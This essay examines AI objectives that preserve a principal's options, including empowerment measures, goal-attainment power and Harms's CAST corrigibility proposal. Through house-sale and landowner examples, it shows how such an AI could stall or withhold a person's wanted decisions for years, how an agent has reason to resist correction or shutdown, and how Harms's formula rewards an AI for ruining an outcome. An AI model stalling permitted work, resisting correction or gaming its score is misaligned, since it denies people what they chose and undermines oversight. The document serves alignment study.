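# When an AI that keeps its principal's options open prevents commitment and action

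## Why an AI might be told to keep options open

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence give a system the task of protecting what its users can still choose, rather than working out what they want and delivering it. The system tries to leave them able to get many different things, including things they have not thought of yet, and counts the loss of these possibilities as a harm. Researchers proposed such objectives as a safeguard against machines that pursue a badly specified goal. But almost every important decision rules something out, so the system can treat a decision the person wants as harmful.

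Suppose a homeowner wants to sell her house. An AI assistant handles the paperwork, and its developers have rewarded it for keeping her future choices as wide as it can. When a buyer makes a good offer, the assistant suggests a second valuation, then a survey of the roof, then a pause to see whether interest rates fall. Each suggestion is sensible on its own, but the assistant makes them all because delay keeps more options open. While the offer stands, the owner can sell the house, live in it, let it or leave it to her daughter. After the sale, she has the money and whatever it buys. Keeping the house therefore scores higher on the assistant's measure of her options, and it will still score higher next month for the same reason.

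The owner here is the principal, the person or group an AI system serves and takes instructions from. The assistant has an option-preserving objective, which is a goal or penalty that encourages it to keep or widen what people can still choose or reach. An event closes options if the principal can no longer reach some outcome that was possible before it. A fire that destroys the house closes options, and so does the sale. The sale is also a commitment because the principal closes those options on purpose, but an objective that considers only what remains within reach does not account for that difference.

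### Mistakes that people can still repair

The case for such objectives starts with the difficulty of specifying an AI's goals correctly. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that as the goals of AI systems grow more complex, programmers become less likely to specify them perfectly on the first try. Automated search is good at finding solutions that meet a specification as written but not as intended. Their example is a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Human values are harder to specify than an oscillator. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe them as tacit, dependent on context and still changing, which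 suggests that there may be no finished specification to write down.

An error of this sort does limited harm as long as people can stop the program and rewrite it. Soares and colleagues worried that a capable system would have a reason to prevent them from doing so. Suppose an agent maximizes some quantity U, but its programmers meant it to maximize something else, U*. If they correct it, it will stop producing U, so the correction is a loss by its current standard. Even if the agent understands what the programmers meant, it still has this reason to resist, because it maximizes U rather than U*.

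"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and sets four minimum requirements. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

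Making an agent unsure about its goal does not ensure that it will let people turn it off. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent told to maximize people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can always voice their dissatisfaction if it misbehaves. The agent would have a reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

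Corrigibility is attractive because it doesn't require a full theory of what is good. Nayebi (2026) describes it as a more "universally neutral" target than the whole of human value, since the system only has to remain open to correction if it goes astray. But an AI's obedience is of little use to a principal who discovers an error after every alternative has gone. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told 80,000 Hours that when a new aeroplane crashes, its builders go back to the drawing board, but nobody can do that after an AI mistake that kills everyone. The advice to keep an AI correctable therefore leads to the broader advice to keep options open.

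### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out a careful version of that advice half a century ago, for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, studied development that nobody can undo. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. In the first, somebody decides whether to develop a tract of land or preserve it. At the start of the second, the uncertainty about future benefits clears up, and land that is still undeveloped can go either way. With selling the house in the place of developing the land, the two choices are worth:

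Wait: B₁(keep) + E[max{B₂(keep), B₂(sell)}]

Sell now: B₁(sell) + E[B₂(sell)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the two periods, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The "max" is inside the average because the owner who waits chooses after learning which future she is in.

For example, the buyer might offer $300,000 and hold the offer for a month. Selling today saves the owner $10,000 in upkeep and interest, so an immediate sale is worth $310,000. In a month the city will announce whether a railway station will open nearby, and both answers are equally likely. The house is worth $340,000 to her with the station and $240,000 without it. Waiting lets her keep the house if the station is coming and sell it for $300,000 if it isn't. Waiting is therefore worth $320,000 on average, $10,000 more than selling today.

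Without the announcement, she could still wait a month, but she would know no more at the end of it than she does today. Keeping the house is worth $290,000 on average and selling it $300,000, so the best she can do after waiting is $300,000. Selling today is better by $10,000.

Economists call the $20,000 difference between the two waiting figures the quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision, and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. Fisher proves that it is never negative, because picking the best option for each outcome does at least as well on average as picking one option in advance. Fisher also writes that it is zero if the decision maker learns nothing by waiting.

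Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's model also assumes that information arrives with time, whatever the decision. That holds for the railway station, but not for an owner who wonders whether life in a small flat would suit her. Another month in the house will teach her very little about that, and she would have to move to find out.

An objective that rewards open options for their own sake ignores whether the owner will learn anything by waiting. Once she has heard the announcement and made up her mind, the quasi-option value of waiting is zero, even though she can still reach as many outcomes as before. Waiting is justified only if the chance of learning something is large enough. If the announcement comes within the month with probability q, waiting has an expected gain of $20,000 × q and costs $10,000, so it pays only when q is above one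 half. A defender of such objectives could argue that people change their minds, so there is always something left to learn. Even if that is true, a bare possibility that the owner will change her mind does not justify holding up the sale.

### States, actions and discounting

Researchers usually define these objectives in terms of decision processes. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For example, the house is unsold, the offer is open, and the city has announced nothing. An action is something an agent can do in that state, such as accepting the offer. The action leads to a new state, often only with some probability. For instance, the sale may fall through after the offer is accepted because the buyer can't get a mortgage. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, or the probability of each action it might take. The assistant's policy could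 be to suggest another check whenever an offer is open.

A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later step counts. With a factor of 0.99 per month, something a year away keeps about 89% of its weight, compared with about 28% at 0.9. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses one such factor for the person, which lowers the value of a goal she reaches late, and another for the robot, which sets how much her power in later periods counts. If the robot's factor is higher than hers, it can choose a month's delay that she would reject.

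An irreversible transition is a move to a state from which no series of actions leads back. Taken literally, this definition covers nearly everything. Heitzig and Potham assume for simplicity that their model world never returns to an earlier state, so in that world waiting a month is as irreversible as selling. It is more useful to ask which outcomes a step puts out of reach. By this test, waiting to sell also closes options if the buyer goes elsewhere.

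### Corrigibility as the only aim

The most thorough proposal to build an AI around its principal's power is "Corrigibility as a Singular Target", or CAST. Harms (2024) set it out in a series of essays that includes *0. CAST*, and Potham and Harms restated it a year later as a research programme for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Under CAST, the system's only objective is to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. It accepts shutdown and changes to its goals without resistance, shows the principal its reasoning and possible flaws, and does not try to protect any other aim. When it faces an irreversible or ambiguous decision, it asks for advice.

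Harms argues for making corrigibility a system's only target, rather than one of several good qualities, because a system that also cares about something else has grounds to resist a correction that would make it care less about that thing. Harms regards corrigibility as nearly unique among goals in being useful without being self-protective, and therefore expected an almost-corrigible system to help its makers finish making it corrigible. In the same essay, Harms concedes that training may instead make a system less corrigible, because letting others change you runs against habits that make an agent effective, and leaves open which effect is stronger. In notes since added to the series, Harms writes that its mathematical measure of corrigibility "failed catastrophically" and that the hope of sliding gradually into full corrigibility also has serious flaws. These problems weaken the plain-language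 proposal less than the formula, but it is still a plan, and Potham and Harms report no experiments.

As written, CAST allows irreversible decisions. Potham and Harms include short stories for teaching the idea to a model. In one, the agent finds a refrigerator door open and closes it, because the principal can easily reopen the door but cannot undo spoilage. Here the agent prefers the reversible course when nobody has given an order. In another, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms class this as a failure, even though it looks kind, because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's power over it. A CAST assistant that behaved as these stories intend would check that the owner understood the sale was final, then file the papers.

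### Power over the AI and power over the world

Whether selling the house reduces the owner's power depends on which power is meant. Her power to correct her assistant includes switching it off, changing its instructions and reading its records, and the sale affects none of these. Her power over the world at large covers where she can live, what she can afford and whom she can help, and the sale removes some of those possibilities. An assistant that protected only her power to correct it would not object to the sale itself.

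*Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* uses the narrow reading and measures how far the human's choice of policy can alter the AI's own policy at a later time. Heitzig and Potham use the wide one. Their robot aims to raise people's ability to attain any of a broad range of possible goals, without forming beliefs about which goals they actually have. They designed it this way because human goals change and are hard to identify. As a result, the robot can fail to distinguish an owner who longs to sell from one who dreads it. Heitzig and Potham note that delaying an irreversible action leaves the person with decision power for longer. But they expect the robot to obey eventually, because if it never carried out a person's orders, that person could not reach the corresponding goals.

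CAST is harder to place between these two readings than its name suggests. Potham and Harms want the principal to control the system's architecture, goals and actions, and also the consequences of those actions. If the assistant files the sale, the sale is a consequence of its action, and the owner cannot correct it afterwards. So even the narrower aim can count against a decision when the AI carries it out. In *5. Open Corrigibility Questions*, Harms (2024) lists as unresolved whether it matters to restrict empowerment to the agent's structure, thoughts, actions and their consequences. It matters a good deal for someone trying to sell a house, because the wider the power an objective protects, the more of her own decisions it can count as losses.

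Keeping her options open may then block four things. The first is the final choice itself, here the sale. The second is a promise, such as a signed undertaking to the buyer that she will not accept a higher bid, which is useful to the buyer only because it binds her. The third is delegation, such as giving her brother authority to settle the terms while she is abroad. The fourth is the assistant's own useful work, because sending a letter, paying a surveyor and filing a deed all have effects that nobody can fully undo.

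## How an objective can count a principal's options

Whether an AI gets in the way of a sale, a promise or a handover depends partly on how its designers turn "options" into a number. Researchers have proposed several methods, most of which lower a person's score when she makes a final choice, but one can give her credit for it.

To compare them, suppose a woman owns an empty plot of land. Each spring she can sign a contract for a house, sign one for a workshop, or wait. If she signs, the builder finishes within the year, and nothing else can ever stand on the plot. If she waits, she has the same three choices the next spring. She never picks the wrong contract by accident, and the builder always delivers what she signed for.

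### Counting them one by one

The simplest method is to count the outcomes the principal can still reach. Before the landowner signs, she has three options, because she can end the year with a house, a workshop or an empty plot, and after she signs she has one.

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that any ranking of menus by freedom of choice that follows three plausible rules must rank them by their number of options. A menu here is a set of options from which a person may pick one. First, all menus with a single option give equal freedom. Second, a menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone. Third, adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change their ranking.

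These rules lead to counting options. A menu that offers only a house ties with one that offers only a garage. Adding a workshop to both preserves the tie, so "house or workshop" ties with "garage or workshop". A workshop alone also ties with a kiosk alone, so adding a garage to each shows that "garage or workshop" ties with "garage or kiosk". Therefore "house or workshop" ties with "garage or kiosk", even though the two menus share no options. The same steps work for menus of any length, so menus of equal length always tie and a longer menu always beats a shorter one.

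Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive". The economist Amartya Sen objected that it ignores what people want. Under this principle, someone who wants to walk home is as free if she may only hop there on one leg as if she may only walk. The landowner would also gain freedom if the council let her fill her plot with rubble, since that would be a fourth option.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the rules to find out which one is responsible for the result. If adding a second option only has to leave freedom no lower, the one new possibility is a ranking in which all menus tie. If removing a shared option may also change the ranking, it becomes possible to rank menus by counting their options up to a fixed number. All of these rankings still ignore what the options are, so Foster traces the result to the rule that all single-option menus tie.

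Foster accepts counting as reasonable when we know nothing about the options except that they differ. But if we know what the person prefers, anyone who defends the rule about single-option menus has to explain why we should ignore those preferences.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) mentions that players of the board game Othello found it generally helps to have many moves available. Counting actions also poses the problem of deciding when two of them are really different, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. For example, a reader can turn a page with either hand and see the same page afterwards.

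Their solution was to borrow from the theory of communication. They treat a person's actions as the signal that a sender transmits, and what she later observes as the signal that arrives. The more the later observation reveals about the earlier action, the more influence she had:

MI(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a) / p(s)]

Empowerment = the maximum of MI(A; S) over all choices of p(a)

Here a is an action, or a sequence of actions, and s is something the person may observe afterwards. A and S stand for the action and the observation before we know which ones occur. p(a) is the probability that she takes action a, p(s|a) is the probability that she then observes s, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. The sum runs over every pair of a and s. MI is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the observation reveals about the action. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose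 answers are equally likely. The maximum is the capacity of the channel from actions to observations.

Each of the landowner's three actions leads with certainty to a different result. The mutual information is highest when each action has a probability of one third. Each then contributes ⅓ × log₂ 3, so her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Once she has signed for a house, the plot will look the same whatever she does next. Then p(s|a) equals p(s), every logarithm is zero, and her empowerment is 0 bits.

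Looking two years ahead does not change these figures, because the plot can still end up in only three states. But Klyubin and colleagues also allow the observation to include everything the person has seen along the way. The landowner could then distinguish five histories over two years: a house or a workshop built in the first year, a house or a workshop built in the second, or no building. Her empowerment before signing would be log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. How much she appears to lose by signing therefore depends on what the modeller lets her observe.

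A later introduction to the measure, also called *Empowerment* (2013), describes it as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". An effect the person never perceives adds nothing to the score. If the workshop would pollute a stream without the landowner ever finding out, her power over the stream doesn't count toward her score.

Klyubin and colleagues had in mind an animal or robot that raises its own empowerment. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead train an AI to raise a person's empowerment. Their measure, "effective empowerment", drops the maximum and uses the mutual information between the person's actual actions and later states, partly because an AI can observe how she behaves but not every way she might behave.

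With this change, if the landowner is certain to sign for a house, her effective empowerment is zero even before she signs, because anyone could predict her action and so it contains no information. An owner who is still undecided has more effective empowerment.

Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment guarantees a lower bound on the average reward a person achieves, which is a reason to expect that it helps people get what they want. The proof assumes that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states and that she can reach every state from the start. But the average is over everything she might have wanted, so the bound gives no guarantee to a landowner who wants a house in particular.

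### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear meaning in terms of the goals a person can attain. They start from goals instead. A goal is a set of states in which the person has what she wanted, and C measures how well she can reach it:

C(s, g) = 1 if the state s already satisfies the goal g

C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)] if it does not

The next state is s′, γ is the person's discount factor, and E is the average over the states that may come next. If the process ends without reaching the goal, C is 0. The average assumes that the person acts as someone with goal g would act, and that the AI follows its own policy. C is therefore the chance that she attains the goal, reduced for every step she has to wait. Her power combines this figure for all her possible goals:

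I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over the goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to goals she can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2.

The landowner has three possible goals: a house, a workshop and an empty plot. The empty plot is included because Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps a person's power from falling below zero. Let γ be 0.9 per year and ζ be 2. While the plot is empty, C is 1 for the empty plot and 0.9 for each building, which is a year away. Her power is log₂(1 + 0.81 + 0.81), or about 1.39 bits. Once the house stands, C is 1 for the house and 0 for the other two goals, so her power is log₂ 1, which is 0 bits. Her power would also be 0 bits if she had wanted a workshop but got the house because she signed the wrong contract.

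Heitzig and Potham derive most of this from axioms. C must depend only on the probabilities of possible futures, be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and rise whenever her prospects at the next step improve. Many formulas meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest.

Their axioms for combining the goals are more restrictive. Neutrality requires that power depend on how attainable her goals are, not on which goals they are. Adding a goal she cannot reach must not change her power. If one goal becomes less attainable and another, already more attainable, becomes even more so by the same amount, her power must rise. Delaying all goals equally must not change which of two situations gives her more power. Power must also add up across unrelated parts of her life. With a few technical conditions, these axioms lead to the logarithm and to a ζ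 above 1.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. For the landowner, the coin tosses could be two careless builders, one who puts up a house or a barn at random and one who puts up a workshop or a shop at random. Leaving discounting aside, she can reach four goals with a chance of one half each, and 4 × (½)² is 1, so her power is 0 bits. With two reliable builders who each put up one known building, it would be 1 bit. Her empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because one can always tell from the finished building which builder she hired.

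The measure also accounts for human error. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who tends to pick the option she wants but sometimes picks another, and whose accuracy grows with a number β. The more options she has, the more often she makes this mistake, and every C falls. They calculate that an AI maximizing her power would offer her about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is about six when β and ζ both equal 2. An AI maximizing empowerment would offer as many as it could.

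If a person can reach k goals with certainty and without delay, her power is log₂ k. The measure then ranks situations exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's count does, and neutrality has much the same effect as their rule about single-option menus. Foster's defence of counting also applies, because Heitzig and Potham's AI has no beliefs about the person's actual goals and so has little reason to favour one over another. The defence is much weaker for an assistant that has heard the landowner talk about her house for two years.

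Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise, in which the AI gradually learns about the person's goals and weights each by how likely it is to be hers. Suppose the AI gives the house a weight of 90% and the other two goals 5% each. The weighted sum is about 0.82 while the plot is empty and 0.9 once the house stands, so signing raises her power. With equal weights, signing lowers it. However, this approach requires the AI to guess what she wants.

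Both empowerment and goal-attainment power also depend on how finely the modeller divides up the world. If the finished house can be a home, a rental or a shuttered building, and the landowner can switch to any of these in one step, she has three possible next states after signing. Her one-step empowerment is then 1.58 bits both before and after signing, so the measure no longer registers a loss. Heitzig and Potham list the level of detail and the choice of possible goals among the places where a "convenient" but inaccurate model could mislead an AI.

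### Value-sensitivity power

Harms started from a different idea, in the series of essays on corrigibility. A person has power over some part of the world if her values shape it through what she does. To measure this, Harms compared what happens when she acts on her own values with what happens when she acts on values drawn at random:

Power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here v is a function that scores outcomes by her values, and d is the outcome of the action she takes because of those values. In the second term, d′ is the outcome of the action she takes because of some other values, v′. Her original v scores both outcomes. The result is her power for one set of values, and Harms then averages over many possible sets.

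Suppose the landowner gives a house 60 points, a workshop 20 and an empty plot −20. If she acts on her values, she signs for a house and gets 60. Someone with random values is equally likely to pick any of the three, which gives an average of 20 on the landowner's scale. Her power over the plot is the difference between these two scores, 40 points.

She has this power only if the outcome depends on her action. In Harms's example, Queen Alice has no power because her servants bring her favourite food whatever she orders.

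The difference from the other measures appears once the landowner has signed a contract for a house and her AI has to deal with it. The AI can file the contract, hold back whichever contract she signed this year and file next year's, or hold back every contract permanently.

| What the AI does | Empowerment next spring | Goal-attainment power next spring | Value-sensitivity power of this spring's choice |
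|---|---|---|---|
| Files the contract | 0 bits | 0 bits | 40 points |
| Holds it back for a year | 1.58 bits | 1.39 bits | 0 points |
| Holds back every contract | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 points |

Empowerment and goal-attainment power are highest next spring if the AI holds the contract back for a year. Permanent refusal maximises neither, because an owner whose AI never files anything cannot get a house. Value-sensitivity power is highest if the AI files the contract at once. If the AI holds it back, the plot stays empty whether the owner signed for a house or a workshop, so her choice makes no difference.

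This advantage depends on which choice the designer scores. Next spring the house will be there whatever the landowner does, so her power over the plot will then be 60 − 60, or zero. An objective that gave next spring's choice as much weight as her current one could again count her signature as a loss. Harms noticed a similar problem and suggested giving most of the weight to the present.

Harms drew the random values from a fixed distribution that gives more weight to simple ones. If the formula used the values people are likely to have, an AI could raise the score by making those values more random. But the fixed distribution doesn't stop an AI from brainwashing someone if that would give her more power. Harms therefore multiplied the gain in power by a second factor, which shrinks as her likely values move away from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admitted this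 was crude, since it would discourage an AI even from talking to her about the history of philosophy.

### Why Harms withdrew the formula

In 2025 Harms reported that the formula can reward an AI for ruining the outcome. The problem is in the subtracted term. In the full version, the outcome can depend directly on the person's values as well as on her action, because a capable AI may be able to work out what she wants by watching her. In both terms, the values the AI can detect are the random v′. The action matches those values in the subtracted term, where it also comes from v′, but usually not in the first term, where it comes from v.

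An AI can therefore treat the two cases differently. When the person's action conflicts with her apparent values, the AI does what her action calls for, which keeps the first term high. When they agree, it makes the outcome as bad as possible by most people's values, which lowers the subtracted term. If almost everyone would give a poisoned plot −100 points, the landowner's score rises from 40 to 60 − (−100), or 160.

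Real people mostly act on their own values, as a landowner does by signing a contract for a house they want. That is the situation in which this AI would poison the plot.

Harms considered two repairs. The first deletes the subtracted term, which removes the reward for harm. But when the person's instructions are unclear, the AI would then do best to serve whatever most simple values have in common, which might include gathering power until she clarifies them. The second keeps the subtraction and adds another set of random values. Harms recommended discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale, but still defended corrigibility as an AI's only target.

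The fault doesn't affect Harms's point that an AI can increase people's power and still manipulate them. An objective built on empowerment or goal-attainment power would also need separate protection for the principal's values.

Harms's underlying test also still works, because it doesn't need the subtraction. We imagine the person choosing differently and check whether the outcome changes to match. If a flood leaves the landowner's plot fit only for a pond, she has one option left, just as she does after signing for a house, and her empowerment and goal-attainment power are zero in both cases. But if she had signed for a workshop instead of the house, she would have a workshop, whereas the flood would have come whatever she signed.

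## Why waiting can score higher than any choice

When the landowner signed for a house, her AI could raise her score for the next spring by holding the contract back for a year. An AI that plans further ahead has to add up her score over many years, and the total can be highest if it holds back every contract she signs.

### Adding up the springs

Suppose the AI counts only the two buildings. In any spring before a contract goes through, the landowner can still have either one, which gives her log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Afterwards she has 0 bits. The AI adds up the bits with a discount factor of 0.9:

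File in the first spring: 1

File in the nth spring: 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Never file: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

Filing in the second spring scores 1.9 and filing in the tenth scores about 6.5. Each extra year of waiting raises the score, so an AI that never files scores highest. This is deferral, which means putting off a final choice because the open state scores higher than any settled one. A lower discount factor doesn't prevent it. With a factor of 0.5, never filing scores 2 and filing at once still scores 1.

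The result depends on three assumptions, which are not equally important. One is that waiting carries no risk or expense. Suppose instead that the builder has an even chance each year of going bankrupt, which would remove both options. Never filing then scores 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, which is still more than 1. Upkeep on the empty plot would change the result only if the AI counted a year of it as worse than losing a whole bit.

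The example also assumes that the finished house adds nothing to the score. If the house gave the landowner b bits a year, because she could let rooms or run a business from it, filing at once would score 1 + 9b, which is more than 10 when b is above 1. The AI would then file, whether or not she wanted a house, because the house would leave her with more choices than the bare plot.

The third assumption is that the AI counts a house and a workshop among the landowner's options, even though it will never let her have either. These options are nominal, meaning that the plot, the builder and the law allow them but the AI's own behaviour rules them out. An option is usable if she can get it given what the AI will actually do.

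### Counting only usable options

Heitzig and Potham count usable options. Their measure C is the discounted chance that a person attains a goal, given the policy the AI actually follows. They do not work through a case like the landowner's, so the figures below come from applying their formulas to her case.

She has three possible goals: a house, a workshop and an undecided plot. Her own discount factor is 0.99 per year, and ζ is 2. She asks for a building every spring, and the AI files her contract with probability p. For either building, she has it next year with probability p, and otherwise she is back where she started:

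C = 0.99 × [p + (1 − p) × C], so C = 0.99p / (0.01 + 0.99p)

The undecided plot is a goal she has already attained, so its C is 1. Her power each spring is therefore log₂(1 + 2C²) until the AI files, and 0 bits afterwards. The simplest way to combine the years is a plain sum with the AI's own factor of 0.9. Heitzig and Potham prove that their axioms for adding up power over time allow such a sum, although they choose another formula. The expected total is:

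Total = log₂(1 + 2C²) / (0.1 + 0.9p)

| What the AI does | C for each building | Her power while she waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never files | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Files at once | 0.99 | 1.57 bits | 1.57 |
| Files with a 4% chance each spring | 0.80 | 1.19 bits | 8.72 |

Counting usable options moves permanent refusal from the best score to the worst. This supports Heitzig and Potham's claim that their AI would eventually obey, but the wait can be long. A 4% chance of obeying each spring is close to the best fixed chance the AI could pick, and it makes the landowner wait 25 years on average. In any one of those years she has less power than she would with an AI that obeyed promptly, but she has it for many more years.

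### How much discounting helps

The delay is long partly because it costs so little at these discount factors. If either the landowner or the AI is less patient, the best chance of filing goes up:

| Her discount factor | The AI's discount factor | Best chance of filing each spring | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | about 1.6% | about 64 years |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | about 4% | about 25 years |
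| 0.9 | 0.99 | about 10% | about 10 years |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | about 17% | about 6 years |

Giving the AI the same discount factor as the person it serves doesn't solve the problem. When both factors are 0.9 she waits six years, and when both are 0.99 she waits 64. Either delay lowers C to about 0.61 for the building she wants. The AI accepts this reduction because it adds up the years in which she could get a building, even though she wants the building itself.

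To make the AI file at once, its designers would have to make it almost indifferent to the future. If the landowner's factor is 0.99, the AI's has to be below about 0.012, so that it gives next year's power at most about 1.2% of the weight it gives this year's. If her factor is 0.9, the AI's has to be below about 0.13. Heitzig and Potham set the AI's factor to 0 in their worked case of an AI that asks for an order to be confirmed. That removes the incentive to wait, so we can't infer from the case how promptly a more far-sighted AI would act.

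Making the AI this short-sighted would also remove much of what makes the objective attractive. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to be careful about giving someone the means to harm themselves, because the harm could leave that person with less power later. An AI with a factor of 0 would ignore that later loss. The concern for the future that makes the AI guard against accidents also makes it put off the landowner's house.

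### A date that the AI will not keep

With the original factors, 0.99 for her and 0.9 for the AI, a plan to file on a set date does better than a fixed chance of filing each spring. The total is highest, at about 11.8, if the AI files in the 22nd spring.

When the 22nd spring arrives, however, the AI faces the same choice as in the first. If it files, the landowner has 0 bits in every later year, whereas if it sets a new date, she has more than 0 bits until then. So an AI that reconsiders every spring will postpone again. It would also ignore the result of a 4% lottery, because if the draw came up "file", drawing again would score higher. But if it always postpones, the buildings are no longer options she can use, and the total it was trying to protect is 0.

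*An optimal stopping paradox* makes the same point with a reward that grows as long as it is left alone. Someone who decides only by looking ahead and applies the same rule at every moment will either stop immediately or never stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* treats this as an instance of a general problem, in which each choice in a series seems to serve a person well but the series as a whole does not.

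Two features of Heitzig and Potham's model keep their AI from postponing forever. Their world is finite, so there is a last spring. Nothing follows it, so filing and not filing score the same, and their rule gives the two actions equal chances. In every earlier spring, waiting scores higher because it leaves the landowner an even chance of getting her building. Under the plain sum, an AI that always took the higher-scoring action would therefore wait until the last spring and then choose at random.

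The other feature is that their AI chooses its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, so there is some chance that it files in any given spring. Heitzig and Potham included this randomness to guard against errors in the AI's model and gaps in the measure. The landowner would get her house early only because the AI sometimes picks the lower-scoring action.

### Landesman's charitable trust

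The puzzle is sharpest if the landowner doesn't mind waiting at all, because then no filing date is best. As her discount factor approaches 1, the score for filing in the nth spring approaches 15.85 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). In that limit, filing a year later always scores higher, but never filing scores 0.

Philosophers know this structure from *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (Landesman, 1995). In the version in *Paradoxes from A to Z* (Clark, 2012), someone puts money into a trust that will one day pay for the fight against famine and poverty. The money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do, and the world goes on forever. Whatever date the trustees choose for spending the money, they could help more people by choosing a later one, so if they always follow that reasoning, they help nobody.

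The trustees know that a trust that never pays out is worthless, but an AI that counts nominal options lacks that safeguard, because it gives its highest score to never filing. Counting usable options instead puts the AI in the same position as the trustees.

Clark recommends satisficing, which means choosing something good enough when no option is best. The trust's fund will eventually be large enough to end famine and poverty altogether, and the trustees can defend paying out then because that was its purpose. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* considers the same solution and notes that it fails if the cost of solving the world's problems grows faster than the fund.

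Satisficing is harder with the landowner's options. An AI could go through the possible dates in order and take the first whose total is high enough. With her factor back at 0.99, a threshold of 1.5 would make it file in the first spring, but a threshold of 5 would make it wait until the fourth. The objective gives the designers no basis for choosing a threshold. The trust has a purpose that the money can fulfil, whereas an objective that values options for their own sake doesn't specify what they are for. The landowner could supply a purpose by telling the AI that she wants a house, but then her wish would determine the date instead of the count of options.

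In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) class Landesman's trust as a realistic variant of a more fanciful puzzle. A man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell in exchange for two days in Heaven. Each evening, as he leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Each offer is worth taking, but if he takes them all, he spends eternity in Hell.

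Arntzenius and colleagues deny that a series of rational decisions can form an irrational pattern. A person only ever faces one decision at a time, they argue, and someone who gets each of them right has done nothing wrong. Such a person can still end up badly off, which the ability to make a binding commitment can prevent. If they are correct, better reasoning will not stop the landowner's AI from postponing, and its designers would have to bind it to a plan. She would then get her house at some point, but if the AI chose the plan that scored highest, it would commit itself to waiting until the 22nd spring.

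### The total that Heitzig and Potham chose

Instead of a plain sum of power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that penalises years in which people have very little. It has three parameters, which set how strongly the AI should avoid inequality between people (ξ), inequality between times (η) and uncertainty (ρ). With one person and all three set to 1, the AI tries to minimise an expected cost:

Cost = E[2^(−I₀) + 0.9 × 2^(−I₁) + 0.81 × 2^(−I₂) + …]

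I₀ is the landowner's power this spring, I₁ is her power next spring, and so on. The penalty is 1 for a year at 0 bits and ½ for a year at 1 bit. If an AI acts promptly, the penalty for the spring in which it files her contract is about 0.34, because she has 1.57 bits then.

The total penalty for filing at once depends on where the model ends. Heitzig and Potham assume that every course of events leads to a terminal state, which they count once. If the signed contract is terminal, the penalty is 0.34 + 0.9, or 1.24. If the model instead continues forever and the landowner has nothing left to decide about the plot, each later year adds 1 before discounting, and the total is 0.34 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.34.

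| What the AI does | Cost if signing ends the accounting | Cost if life goes on at 0 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Files at once | 1.24 | 9.34 |
| Files with a 4% chance each spring | 3.50 | 5.88 |
| Never files | 10 | 10 |

Lower costs are better, so the AI files promptly in the first case and late in the second. Reconsidering every spring doesn't change this. If costs are counted only until signing, the remaining cost is 1 for filing now and 1.24 for waiting a year and then filing. If costs are also counted after signing, the remaining cost is 10 for filing now and 9.34 for waiting a year.

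The landowner gets her house in the first column because an ending stops the penalties from piling up, so the result doesn't show that the formula works. Almost any ending has this advantage. Suppose the AI immediately signs the plot away as land on which nobody may ever build, and the model stops there. She has 0 bits this spring and 0 bits at the end, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. That is worse than giving her the house but better than the 3.50 for making her wait.

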